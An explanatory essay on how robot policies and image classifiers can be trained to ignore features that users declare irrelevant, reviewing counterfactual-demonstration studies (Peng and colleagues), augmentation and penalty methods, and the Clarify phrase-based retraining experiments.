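# Asking non-expert users which features a trained policy should ignore

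## What it means for a trained policy to ignore a feature

A machine that learns from examples often reacts to things that should make no difference. One remedy is to ask the machine's user what those things are, and then train the machine to be insensitive to them. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) tests this remedy in a laboratory study and introduces it with the example of a household robot. The factory trained the robot to fetch mugs, but only ceramic and metal ones. Its new owner, who has a glass mug, says "get my mug", and the robot crashes. The glass mug is about the same size and shape as the ceramic ones, so the movements the robot had already learned would have worked.

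The robot's *policy* is the trained function that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes, written π: S → A, where S is the set of possible states of the scene and A is the set of actions. A *feature*, which some papers call a "concept", is a nameable property of the situation, such as the mug's material, its colour, or the distance from the gripper to a laptop. A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person performing the task. A robot can copy the demonstrated actions directly, or it can use the demonstrations to estimate a *reward function*, a numerical score of how well behaviour meets what the user wants, and then search for behaviour that scores well. Robotics papers often make the score a weighted sum of features, R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s), where φᵢ(s) is the value of the i-th feature in state s and θᵢ is how much this user cares about it, so a feature with weight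 zero does not affect what counts as good behaviour.

The glass mug is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Peng and colleagues separate shifts in the scene (a new material) from shifts in the reward (a user who wants something other than what the factory rewarded). Many failures of this kind stem from a *spurious correlation*, a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Every mug in the factory was opaque, so "grasp the mug" and "grasp the opaque thing" fit the training data equally well.

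Current robot models still have this problem, though not always with the features one would expect. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), a benchmark that tested six of them in simulation, added distracting objects to familiar scenes. A distractor of the same colour as the target lowered the models' success rate by only about five percentage points. A distractor placed where the target usually stands lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 22% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97% to 4%, because the models had learned where the target tends to be. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports that, on real robots, a similar object next to the target, such as a carrot beside a cucumber, lowered π0.5's success rate from 90% to 35% over two tasks of ten trials each. An owner who had to explain such a failure could easily misidentify the cause.

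### Invariance, stated exactly

To ignore a feature is to be *invariant* to it: the output stays the same when that feature changes and all else is equal. Write the state as a list of features, s = (s₁, …, s_d). A policy is invariant to feature j if

π(s) = π(s′) for every two states s and s′ that differ only in feature j.

If a policy ignores the mug's material, the arm makes the same movement when a glass mug replaces the ceramic one and nothing else in the kitchen changes. If the glass mug is also further to the left, the arm may move differently, as it should.

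In a camera image, though, changing the mug's material also changes the highlights and whatever shows through its side. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that covers such cases. Let Z be the feature that should have no influence, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if its output is the same whichever value Z takes, so that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any pair of values z and z′ (strictly, "almost everywhere", which exempts cases of probability zero). The two images can differ in thousands of pixels, provided the change in Z caused every difference. Nobody observes both images, because the mug on the table is either glass or ceramic at any one moment. Ordinary data therefore cannot confirm the property, and a direct test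 needs a simulator or an image editor to produce the missing image.

### Why relevance depends on the user

Suppose two people own the same robot and give it the same instruction, but one wants any mug and the other wants the blue one. For the first person, colour is a *task-irrelevant feature*, one that should not affect behaviour given what this user wants from this task. For the second, colour determines which mug the robot should pick up. The designer cannot settle this in advance because it depends on the user's preference, which cannot be determined from the robot, the kitchen or the command. Material can matter too. Peng and colleagues point out that an owner who asks for a mug might regard the glass object as a cup and not want it. Users can also accept some values of a feature and reject others, such as accepting blue and green mugs but not red ones.

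The data alone often cannot show which features a policy should ignore. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intended. The textbook definition of a spurious correlation, repeated in the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), is a correlation that does not imply causation, but Bell and Wang found a causal definition in only 12 of the 287 papers they reviewed. Where the other papers gave a reason for calling a correlation spurious, it was that the correlation would not generalise (126 papers), was not relevant to the task (104), could do harm (80), or was one a human would not use (53). Veitch and colleagues, who do work with causal definitions, likewise say that whether a predictor of a film review's sentiment may use the film's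 genre depends on what the predictor is for.

Demonstrations carry some information about the user's wishes, but they are ambiguous about whether a feature should be ignored. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care a great deal but have needed all their attention to keep the cup upright. The paper models the probability of a demonstration τ as proportional to exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)), where θᵢ is again how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstration reflects that care. Because the two numbers enter only as a product, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well when βᵢ is near zero. More demonstrations given with the same inattention do not help, but asking the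 person about the laptop might.

The choice of invariances is a matter of alignment (whether a system does what people want from it) as well as robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change). A robot that ignores colour is more robust because it fetches mugs of every colour equally well, but it can't reliably fetch the blue mug for an owner who wants that one. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) make this connection explicit in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They argue that a robot's internal picture of a task should capture everything relevant to the person, leave out what is irrelevant, take the person little time and effort to convey, and be interpretable to people. The first three requirements conflict, and most of the disagreement over asking users is about how much of one to give up for another.

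### Three ways to enforce a declaration

Once a user has declared a feature irrelevant, an engineer has to make the policy insensitive to it.

The most direct way to make a policy ignore a feature is to delete it from the input. A *relevance mask* is a list of ones and zeros, m = (m₁, …, m_d), that marks which parts of the input a model should use. Multiplying each component of the state by its entry in the mask sets the irrelevant components to zero. The policy then cannot react to the deleted value itself, but it can still react to other inputs that reveal it, such as the glint of glass when the material label is deleted.

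With *data augmentation*, the engineer keeps the input but adds copies of the training examples in which the feature is different and the correct action is the same. In the kitchen, one demonstration of picking up the glass mug becomes several, with the mug edited to look ceramic, metal or wooden and the recorded movements unchanged. This is soft, since the policy becomes only as invariant as the added examples make it. Studies disagree about whether such invariance survives on unfamiliar data. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) found that it deteriorated rapidly under even slight drift in the images, while invariance from a penalty or from the network's design held up. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that it carried over mildly, and *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found it fairly robust on a completely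 different dataset. All three tested image networks, not robots, so they don't show how an augmented robot policy would perform in a new kitchen.

The remaining option is to penalise changes in output. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, apply it to a learned reward function r. They take a state s, add random noise to one component j to get s⁽ʲ⁾, and measure how much the reward moves. The training objective becomes

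J = L + λ · E[ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)| ],

where L is the ordinary loss for failing to fit the demonstrations and E is an average over training examples. The factor (1 − mⱼ) switches the penalty on only for components that the mask marks irrelevant. The penalty is as soft or hard as λ makes it. If the mask is mistaken and λ is moderate, the demonstrations can still pull the model back towards using the feature; deletion allows no such recovery. Hwang and colleagues saw this difference when a language model wrote the masks and got some of them wrong: zeroing the inputs did poorly, and the penalty held up.

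*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) compared all three methods on a classifier of toxic comments that scored "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2%. The paper measured the average change in score when one identity word replaced another in harmless comments. For the original classifier, it was 0.140. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder, which is close to deletion, necessarily reduced it to zero. Augmentation reduced it only to 0.127, while a penalty reduced it to 0.071 with λ = 0.05 and to 0.007 with λ = 1. None of the methods helped much with identity words outside the training list, where the average change fell from 0.091 to between 0.076 and 0.090.

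### Wrong and missed declarations

A user can make two kinds of error. They make a *wrong declaration* when they call a feature irrelevant although it matters, and a *missed declaration* when they treat a feature as relevant although it does not matter.

The usual cost of a missed declaration is extra training data. Suppose mugs come in ten colours and four materials, and the policy needs an example of each combination. That makes forty. If the user says that colour is irrelevant, four will do, and if the user fails to say so, the forty remain. This is tedious, but the robot is no worse off than if nobody had asked. (It is also no better off. If the overlooked feature is the one that made the robot crash, the robot goes on crashing until somebody supplies the data.)

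A wrong declaration can introduce new errors. If the owner of the blue mug carelessly says that colour doesn't matter, augmentation fills the training set with examples in which reaching for a red mug is correct. If colour is deleted from the input instead, no number of further demonstrations will repair the policy, because it never receives the colour. Garg and colleagues found comments that are insults because of the identity word, so ignoring the word is a mistake. Their most heavily penalised classifier got 83 comments wrong that the original had got right, and 27 of these were of that kind. A standard measure of overall performance stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it would not have revealed the loss. A wrong declaration about colour does no harm if all the owner's mugs are blue. The harm depends on how often the feature varies in use and how serious the resulting mistakes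 are. A mistake with a laptop next to a full cup is more serious than reaching for the wrong mug.

The form of the question affects which error people are likely to make. If users are asked for a complete list of what matters, every omission becomes a wrong declaration, because unlisted features are ignored. If they are asked to name individual features that don't matter, anything they leave out is kept, so an omission is a missed declaration. Complete lists are also hard to produce. Bobu and colleagues call it unrealistic to specify in advance every feature a person may care about, and Peng and colleagues note that users struggle to do so.

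Many systems nonetheless infer what to ignore from a remark about what matters. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and a language model adds the laptop to the robot's features, broadens that feature to all electronics, and removes a bowl. Removing the bowl may well be right, but it was the language model that declared it irrelevant, not the user, who never mentioned it.

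Whether asking users is worthwhile depends on three things. The first is whether *non-expert users*, people without training in machine learning or robotics, can reliably name a feature that should not matter, and how much help they need. Many participants in the studies had some experience, which makes this harder to judge. The second is whether a policy trained on their answers does better than one with *learned invariance*, where the policy learns from demonstrations to ignore a feature that no one has named, through a method such as *TransMASK* (2026). The third is how badly the policy behaves when a user says that a feature is irrelevant but it matters.

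## A laboratory study of asking users why a policy failed

A person who watches a robot crash into a coffee table on its way to a glass mug can't tell whether the table, the mug's position or the mug's material caused the failure, because the crash would look the same in each case. Peng and colleagues therefore show the user a second run, in which the only change is that the mug is ceramic, and the same robot succeeds. They then ask whether that difference should affect the task. The second run is a *counterfactual demonstration*, a run of the policy in an edited scene that shows which change would have made it succeed. Peng and colleagues knew of no earlier work that used counterfactuals to collect feedback for adapting a robot.

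In two earlier versions of the work, users answered a different question. Peng, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adaptation via Human Diagnosis of Task Distribution Shift*, showed participants a masked image of the scene, which represented how the policy understood the task, and asked whether a failing agent had misunderstood the goal or didn't know how to reach it. Participants did significantly better with the mask than from the agent's actions alone. Peng's master's thesis (2023), *Leveraging Humans to Detect and Fix Representation Misalignment*, kept that distinction and introduced the three phases of diagnosis, feedback and adaptation. The published study kept the phases but changed the question to one about features.

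### From a failed run to a retrained policy

The method requires a trained policy, a user, and an editor that can change one feature of a scene without changing the rest. It works without information about the data the factory used to train the policy.

The robot attempts the task, and the user says whether it succeeded. If it failed, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene, for instance by guiding the arm to the glass mug. The system then searches for a change to the starting scene that would have led the policy to make the same movements. It tries a ceramic mug, a blue mug, a kitchen without the coffee table and so on, and runs the policy in each. Of the edits that work, it keeps the one that alters the fewest features. Formally, it looks for the edited scene s₀ᶜᶠ that minimises

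Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s₀′)ᵢʲ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢʲ], subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε for every time step t.

Here s₀′ is the starting scene in which the robot failed. Φ turns a scene into a list of features, with one entry for each property j of each object i, and the sum counts the entries that the edit changed. In the constraint, aₜʰ is the user's action at time t, aₜᶜᶠ is the policy's action at that time in the edited scene, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as a match.

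Because the constraint compares movements in two different scenes, it can be met only where the same movements are right in both. Swapping the glass mug for a ceramic one can meet it. If the robot failed because the mug stood on the other side of the table, no change of colour or material will make its old movements match the new demonstration, and the search finds nothing. The constraint also requires the policy to match the user's actions step for step, which it may never do if the user takes a detour to the mug or hesitates for a second. Peng and colleagues mention that one could compare whole trajectories instead, which would allow more variation.

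When the search succeeds, the user sees the failed run, the successful run and the feature that differs, and says whether that feature should affect the task. If it should not, the system augments the data by making one copy of the user's demonstration for each possible value of the feature. It then fine-tunes the existing policy on these copies instead of training a new one. If the feature should affect the task, the policy gets only the original demonstration. The cycle repeats until the user stops reporting failures.

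The smallest edit may not be the best one to show people. Peng and colleagues adapted the rule of showing it from work on image classifiers, where it isolates the feature that changed the classifier's output. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested whether people like such explanations, using a model's predictions instead of a robot's behaviour. In a pilot with 20 crowd-workers, people preferred the counterfactual closest to the original input in only 63.81% of cases. This doesn't count directly against the rule, because people can prefer one explanation and learn more from another.

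### How much training data one answer produces

The largest of the study's three test domains is VIMA, a simulated tabletop where a robotic arm picks up one object and places it on another. Objects come in 81 colours and 29 shapes. If a user demonstrates the task once and says that the first object's colour is irrelevant, the system can produce that demonstration in all 81 colours, including the original. If the user says that shape is irrelevant too, it can produce 81 × 29 = 2,349 versions. If both features of the second object are also irrelevant, it can produce 2,349², or about 5.5 million. This is why the paper says the approach scales exponentially with the number of visual aspects in the scene. In MIT's *A faster way to teach a robot*, Peng explains the motive by saying she wants to demonstrate with one mug, not 30,000.

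These are upper limits, and they assume that the user's movements stay correct in every copy. This is fair in VIMA, where an action specifies little more than where to pick something up and where to put it down. But a real gripper has to close differently on a bowl and on a block, so copying one grip across 29 shapes would fill the training data with bad grips. Copying it across colours is safer. All the experiments were in simulation, and the MIT article lists real robots as a next step.

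The search becomes slow for the same reason. With two objects on the table, there are 216 ways to change a single colour or shape and more than 16,000 ways to change two. The system must run the policy to test each one. Peng and colleagues searched by brute force, with privileged access to the order of the objects. To save time, they checked whether an object's presence affected the robot before trying its possible colours and shapes.

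The copying also multiplies mistakes. If the colour did matter, the policy now trains on the user's one correct demonstration alongside 80 copies that wrongly show other colours as equally acceptable.

### The pilot: five people without help

Before the main study, Peng and colleagues checked whether people needed the counterfactuals. Five participants each tried to select the features that mattered in five tabletop tasks. None of them identified the right set more often than chance. The test was hard, since even the colour and shape of two objects give 16 possible sets, only one of which is right. The debriefing is more informative than the score, because it showed that participants had gone wrong in two opposite ways.

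Two of them listed too much. Told to "pick up the flower and put it on the pan", they correctly selected the shapes of both objects but also added the colours, and so failed to declare colour irrelevant. They explained that they couldn't tell how these abstract features would affect the robot, so they included everything. This was a sensible response to a confusing question. They seem to have considered both which features should matter, given the instruction, and which features did matter to the policy, which depended on training they had never seen.

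The other three left out a feature that mattered. For "pick up the object and put it on the blue pan", they selected the goal's colour but forgot its shape, even though the instruction says "pan". Peng and colleagues attribute this to a failure to imagine other scenes. The goal on the screen was a pan, so the participants assumed it always would be and saw no need to mention its shape. A robot trained on their answers would put the object on anything blue.

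These omissions count as wrong declarations because participants in the pilot were asked to list what matters. They were not asked which features could change freely, and five participants are too few to show how common either error is. The results do suggest that people need to see a feature vary before they think about it, and counterfactual demonstrations can show them that variation.

### The main study: twenty people, with and without counterfactuals

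The main study took place in person at MIT, with 20 participants aged 18 to 35. About a quarter reported a technical background, and two had worked with machine learning. Most therefore counted as non-expert users, but young people on or near a technical campus are not very typical of future robot owners.

The study also used two domains simpler than the tabletop. In one, an agent crosses a small plane to a coloured goal. In the other, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to the goal. In both, the policy had learned from ten demonstrations, and objects came in a few colours. Each participant received 12 tasks covering three kinds of change: an object with a new colour or shape, a new distracting object, and something outside the feature list, such as a goal in a different corner. Each kind appeared once in each simple domain and twice on the tabletop.

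Participants first learned the task and the list of features. They then watched a failed run, selected any features they thought had caused the failure, and said whether those features should matter to the goal. They could select none, and they knew that the true cause might be missing from the list. In the counterfactual condition, they answered the same questions after also seeing the successful run in the edited scene.

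People who saw counterfactuals identified the changed feature significantly more often in all three domains (p < .001 in each), and the difference was largest on the tabletop, which had the most features to choose from. The paper gives the accuracies only in a plot, but the significance levels in its text imply a large effect. Each simple domain produced 60 responses. If half came from each condition and the accuracies were centered near 50%, the difference would have to exceed 40 percentage points to reach p < .001.

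It isn't clear, however, that half the responses came from each condition. The paper calls the experiment "between-subject", meaning that each person works either with counterfactuals or without them, but it also describes participants answering from behaviour alone, "next" seeing a counterfactual, and then repeating the process. The reported total of 240 responses fits a between-subject design, since 20 people times 12 tasks is 240 and asking everyone twice would give 480. If participants did answer twice, some of the improvement could come from seeing the same failure a second time. The chi-squared test also treats the responses as independent, which they weren't under either design, because each person gave several.

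The scoring was more lenient than in the pilot. When an object had changed, a response was correct if it included the right object and the right feature, even if it also included wrong ones. When the change was outside the list, the correct answer was "none". The system had no counterfactual to show in those cases, which gave participants a clue to the answer.

More importantly, identifying the changed feature when a counterfactual is shown is close to a spot-the-difference puzzle, where the participant has to name the one difference between two runs. People evidently can do this, and it is useful for understanding their robot. But by that stage the system has already found the feature through its own search. It still needs the user's judgement of whether the feature should matter, which the accuracy comparison doesn't measure.

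### One wrong answer in five

In some tasks the experimenters assigned a goal for which the changed feature was irrelevant ("go to any goal"), and in others a goal for which it mattered ("go to the blue object"). In the second kind, a counterfactual might show the robot succeeding with a red object, which participants should reject because the assigned goal called for a blue one. They did so 79% of the time.

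Peng and colleagues reasonably call this an exciting finding. Participants answered differently for the two kinds of goal (p < .001), so they weren't simply approving every counterfactual or always calling colour unimportant. In the MIT article, Peng makes the stronger claim that "humans are so good at this type of counterfactual reasoning".

The other 21% of answers were wrong declarations. On the tabletop, one wrong answer about colour would trigger the 80 misleading copies. The procedure has no check that would catch the error before training, though a user who noticed the new behaviour could report another failure and restart the cycle.

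The figure is not very precise because it rests on few answers. In eight of each participant's 12 tasks, the goal could make the feature either relevant or irrelevant, and it was relevant in half of those eight. That gives about 80 answers if all 20 participants saw the counterfactuals, and about 40 if only half did. Even with 80 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 14% to 31%. The paper does not report a figure for goals where the feature was irrelevant. Both figures are needed to assess people's judgement, because a participant who always said "it matters" would score 100% on the reported measure but never reduce the data the robot needs.

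The 79% figure could understate or overstate how well real owners would do. Participants had to read and remember somebody else's goal, so some errors may have been lapses of attention. An owner who wants the blue mug would probably not forget it. But the assigned goals stated the relevant feature outright, whereas an owner's wishes are often unspoken and sometimes unformed until something goes wrong. Strictly, the result confirms only that people can usually apply a preference once they have been told it, though the paper takes it as confirmation that people have preferences the task definition leaves out.

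### Did better answers produce better policies?

Peng and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing which feature to augment. One chose at random, without human feedback, and another always chose correctly, as a perfect user would. The other two used the choices of unaided participants, who had seen only the failed run, and aided participants, who had also seen counterfactuals. The researchers tested each fine-tuned policy on ten sampled tasks. Policies learned more efficiently when the feedback was more accurate.

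This ordering owes a good deal to the way the comparison worked. The fine-tuning did not use each participant's own answers. It simulated the two human groups by augmenting the correct feature as often as that group had been right in that domain, and a random one otherwise. If a group was right with frequency p, its expected performance is therefore about

p × (performance with perfect feedback) + (1 − p) × (performance with random augmentation).

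Because the aided group had the higher p, it was bound to do better as long as perfect feedback beat random augmentation. The experiment shows that perfect feedback does beat random augmentation, and by how much. This is useful to know because augmenting everything indiscriminately requires no effort from the user, and if it had worked just as well, there would be little reason to ask.

But p measures how often people found the cause of the failure, not how often they judged its relevance correctly. The comparison also covered only tasks in which the changed feature was irrelevant. On those tasks, a system could skip the question, take the user's demonstration, run the search, and augment whatever feature the search found. Where the search was right, the system would match the perfect user. Asking helps only when the feature might matter, because the user can then stop the system from making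 the policy ignore it. The fine-tuning test left out those cases, so it didn't measure the damage from the 21%. It also included no method that learns from demonstrations what to ignore.

The experiment left two other parts of the procedure untested. The method relies on a demonstration from the user, but the experiment used demonstrations from an "oracle", a program that performs the task perfectly, so nobody knows how often the search would fail with a clumsy human demonstration. Participants also chose from a list of features written by the experimenters, which was known to cover most of the changes and included only features the image editor could alter. In a cluttered kitchen, the feature that caused the failure may not be on the list.

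### Other tests of counterfactuals on non-experts

Other experiments help to settle whether the benefit came from the counterfactuals or from a second look. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of 60 people who were not experts in machine learning. (Peng and colleagues name its early version, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), as the work nearest to theirs.) Participants watched two agents play the video game Space Invaders. The researchers had kept one agent from seeing where its own ship was, but the two scored about equally, and people couldn't reliably tell them apart by watching. Half the participants then saw generated images in which a small change to the game made the agent choose a different action. The share who picked out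 the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%, and the share who could also say what was wrong with it rose from zero to 60%.

The other half saw real frames from the game, chosen as the nearest match among 25 million in which the agent had acted differently. Many situations had no close match, so these frames often differed from the original in a dozen distracting ways. In this group, correct identifications fell from 63% to 47%, which was not a statistically significant change, and only 17% found the specific flaw, little better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. This group had the same second look, tutorial and chart of its own answers, but didn't improve, so a second look is unlikely to explain Peng and colleagues' result either. The comparison also shows that it matters whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged. Peng and colleagues had simulators that could change one feature and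 nothing else. A household robot would need to edit camera images, and if the edit also disturbed the shadows or the background, its owner might do no better than the people who saw the distracting frames.

Among later studies, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the same idea, and its design is clearer. The researchers randomly assigned 70 online participants to two groups. In each of four scenarios, participants watched an agent in a simple game world fail to make coffee in a different way, then tried to work out what the researchers had tampered with. They answered by combining one of four objects with one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. One group also saw generated images of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly.

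| What the experimenters changed | Correct without the images | Correct with the images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task did not need | 3% | 27% |
| Moved a necessary object | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked a necessary object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed a necessary object | 42% | 84% |
| All four scenarios | 27% | 65% |

The images more than doubled accuracy overall without making people slower. The top row matters most here because it is the only scenario in which the agent failed because of something that should have made no difference. Without the images, one person in 33 found the cause, which is worse than guessing, and even with them about three quarters got it wrong. This is probably because people look for a cause among the things the task requires. If so, task-irrelevant features are the ones people are least likely to suspect and will need the most help with. This is a single scenario,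 though, and Singh and colleagues had deliberately overfitted their agents so that small changes would break them. They also didn't ask participants whether the object should matter. They propose that the user learn to put the missing object back rather than retrain the agent.

Once the search has found the cause, the system could tell the user "it failed because the mug is glass" instead of giving a counterfactual. This might sometimes work as well, but Peng and colleagues didn't test it. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared both kinds of explanation for rule-based smart homes with 17 people. Participants preferred the plain causal statement when they were short of time and the counterfactual when they wanted to fix a problem. An owner whose robot has failed wants to fix a problem, which favours the counterfactual, but the study measured preferences, not whether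 people answered correctly.

### What has changed since 2023

The study has had little direct follow-up, and nobody appears to have repeated the full procedure with users, from failure to retrained policy. Scopus listed eight citations of Peng and colleagues by April 2026. The wider field has also moved slowly. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents only in simple settings, such as gridworlds and Atari games. The procedure repeats until the user is satisfied, which assumes that users can tell whether the retrained policy has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) did examine this assumption, in a controlled study comparing ways of demonstrating the change.

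The larger shift has been toward having models, rather than users, diagnose failures. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) takes successful robot runs and spoils each by changing a single factor, such as the grasp or the timing. Because the change is known, the cause of the failure is too, so the examples can train a model to diagnose failures. This is the single-edit idea in reverse, with no user involved. Peng and several of her co-authors have also given language models part of the work of choosing features, as in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024).

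Finding the cause of a failure remains valuable even for the strongest models. *LEAF* (2026) had general-purpose AI agents control robots and gave them one more try at tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 43.3% of retries when told only that the last attempt had failed, and in 93.3% when told the physical cause. GPT-6 Astra's success rates were 28.6% and 71.4%. These results rest on only 15 failed attempts for Claude and 14 for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark also supplied the diagnosis, so the results don't show that a user could have provided it. But they suggest that a correct diagnosis can now be enough without 80 augmented copies and a round of fine-tuning. A machine can in principle discover a physical cause alone, but not whether the owner would have accepted a red mug.

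The term "counterfactual demonstration" has acquired a second meaning. In *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting training data on real robots, it means a demonstration that a human operator gives from the same starting point at which the policy failed. Peng and colleagues also ask for such a demonstration before their search begins, but they use the term only for the policy's own run in the edited scene. The operators in *Mulligan* record these demonstrations selectively, because each takes as long as performing the whole task.

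## Studies in which people name what a trained model should not rely on

In Peng and colleagues' study, the system found the feature and participants only had to recognise it. Looking at a model's mistakes and describing their cause in one's own words is harder. Researchers have mostly tested this on classifiers, which output a label instead of an action. Classifiers can have the same problem as policies. For example, one that recognises seabirds by the water behind them relies on something that should not matter. Their mistakes are also easier to collect, because nobody has to run a robot.

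### Describing a classifier's errors in a few words

In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) built a web page where people describe a classifier's errors, and a procedure that retrains the classifier on their descriptions. The page shows labelled images of one class at a time, with correctly classified images on the left and misclassified ones on the right. In the paper's running example, a classifier meant to tell squares from ovals has learned to go by colour, so the page shows blue squares on the left and red squares on the right. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it", in this case with "red".

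Nobody has labelled the images by colour, so the system relies on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns an image I into a vector eᵢ and a phrase T into a vector eₜ, and measures how well they match by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(I, T) = (eᵢ · eₜ) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖eₜ‖).

Images that score above a threshold τ count as containing what the user described. The page shows the user this split and an "Error Score" of 2 × (accuracy − 0.5). Accuracy here measures how well the split separates the classifier's errors from its successes. A useless phrase scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If "red" scores badly, the user can try "crimson", in case CLIP matched "red" to the wrong images, or try size instead of colour.

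For retraining, the phrase and threshold divide the training images of that class into D₊, which match the phrase, and D₋, which don't. The new classifier f minimises the larger of the two average losses:

max( L(f, D₊), L(f, D₋) ).

If the loss is 1.2 on red squares and 0.1 on blue ones, only the red squares affect training until the two losses are equal and colour is no longer a useful shortcut. This method needs no new images, and in the experiments it changed only the network's last layer. It doesn't enforce strict invariance, because it evens out the errors between two groups of images without requiring the output to stay the same when a given square changes colour.

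### What 26 people achieved

Lee and colleagues recruited 26 people online, all native English speakers with some programming experience but not necessarily any knowledge of machine learning. Each worked on two standard test sets. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background usually predicts the answer in the training data. In CelebA, the task is to classify a celebrity as blond or not, and few of the blond celebrities are men. The usual measure for such data is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup of test cases where the model does worst. Waterbirds has four subgroups, one for each combination of bird type and background.

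Participants needed only 2.7 minutes per dataset on average. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.4 | 96.0 | 31.1 | 95.4 |
| Equal weight for each class, no feedback | 48.6 | 95.2 | 65.8 | 93.4 |
| Clarify, mean of 26 participants | 69.8 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 93.2 |
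| Clarify, best participant | 82.5 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 92.9 |
| Clarify, one of the researchers | 75.7 | 83.8 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 81.3 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 91.8 |

Group DRO also minimises the worst group's loss, but it requires a subgroup label for every training image. The best participant did better than Group DRO on Waterbirds and about as well on CelebA, using a few words instead of thousands of labels. The typical participant's result, however, needs several qualifications.

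The averages count only each person's best phrase, the one that led to the highest worst-group accuracy. Identifying that phrase requires the group labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. A real user could choose only by Error Score, and different phrases scored best on that measure. On CelebA, the word "men" appears eight times in the published list of phrases with the best Error Score, but only twice in the list with the best worst-group accuracy. The averages would probably have been lower if the phrases had been chosen by Error Score.

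On Waterbirds, retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 6.4 points but lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%, so the classifiers made about four times as many errors overall. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 7.9 points. Whether a user would accept such a trade depends on how often their images show waterbirds on land.

On CelebA the downside was small, but giving the two classes equal weight, without any feedback, raised worst-group accuracy from 31.1% to 65.8%, about two thirds of the improvement that participants achieved. A control group of random phrases would have shown how much of the rest depended on what people wrote. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a control of this kind, comparing people who accept or discard edited images as training examples with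 a "random teacher" that does so at random.

These networks are also old. The table is for a small version of CLIP, and a larger version reached 79.5% on the worst Waterbirds group with ordinary training. A researcher's phrases raised this only to 81.8%. The gain on CelebA was much larger, from 25.7% to 88.8%, so the larger network still needed correction there.

### Good phrases and bad ones

Lee and colleagues published every phrase that participants entered, and these phrases are better evidence of people's ability than the averages are. On Waterbirds, 18 of the 26 best phrases name some part of the background, including "forest" or "forests" (six times), "trees", "greenery", "sandy beaches" and "water". The people who entered these phrases had found the known fault. "Water" can work as well as "forest", even when the errors are on the images without water, because the objective treats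 both halves of the split alike.

For CelebA, by contrast, only seven of the 26 best phrases mention men or women, even though the classifier's known fault is that it relies on gender. Others include "buns", "glasses", "pink" and "smiles". Some of these may have worked indirectly, for instance if CLIP associates buns with women. Still, these phrases produced a mean of 83.6%, so people didn't need to name the right feature to produce a large improvement.

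The weakest phrases describe the whole class ("bird", "hair") or are impossible to act on ("been generated by ai"). Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some people gave overly generic feedback and others noticed only what was visually obvious, such as a large object.

A few phrases show a problem with the question Clarify asks. On Waterbirds, one participant's best phrase was "beak", and others tried "wings", but a classifier *should* use beaks and wings to recognise a bird. The participants weren't wrong, because the form asked where the classifier fails, not what it should ignore. But the system trains on the answer as though the two questions were the same. Several people also noticed that the CelebA classifier often missed darker or bleached blond hair. The paper counts this as a newly discovered spurious correlation, yet a blond-hair classifier is meant to judge the shade of someone's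 hair. Peng and colleagues did ask their participants what the model should ignore. Leaving that question out does little harm when the fault is a forest behind a duck, but it could do a lot when the description names something the user cares about.

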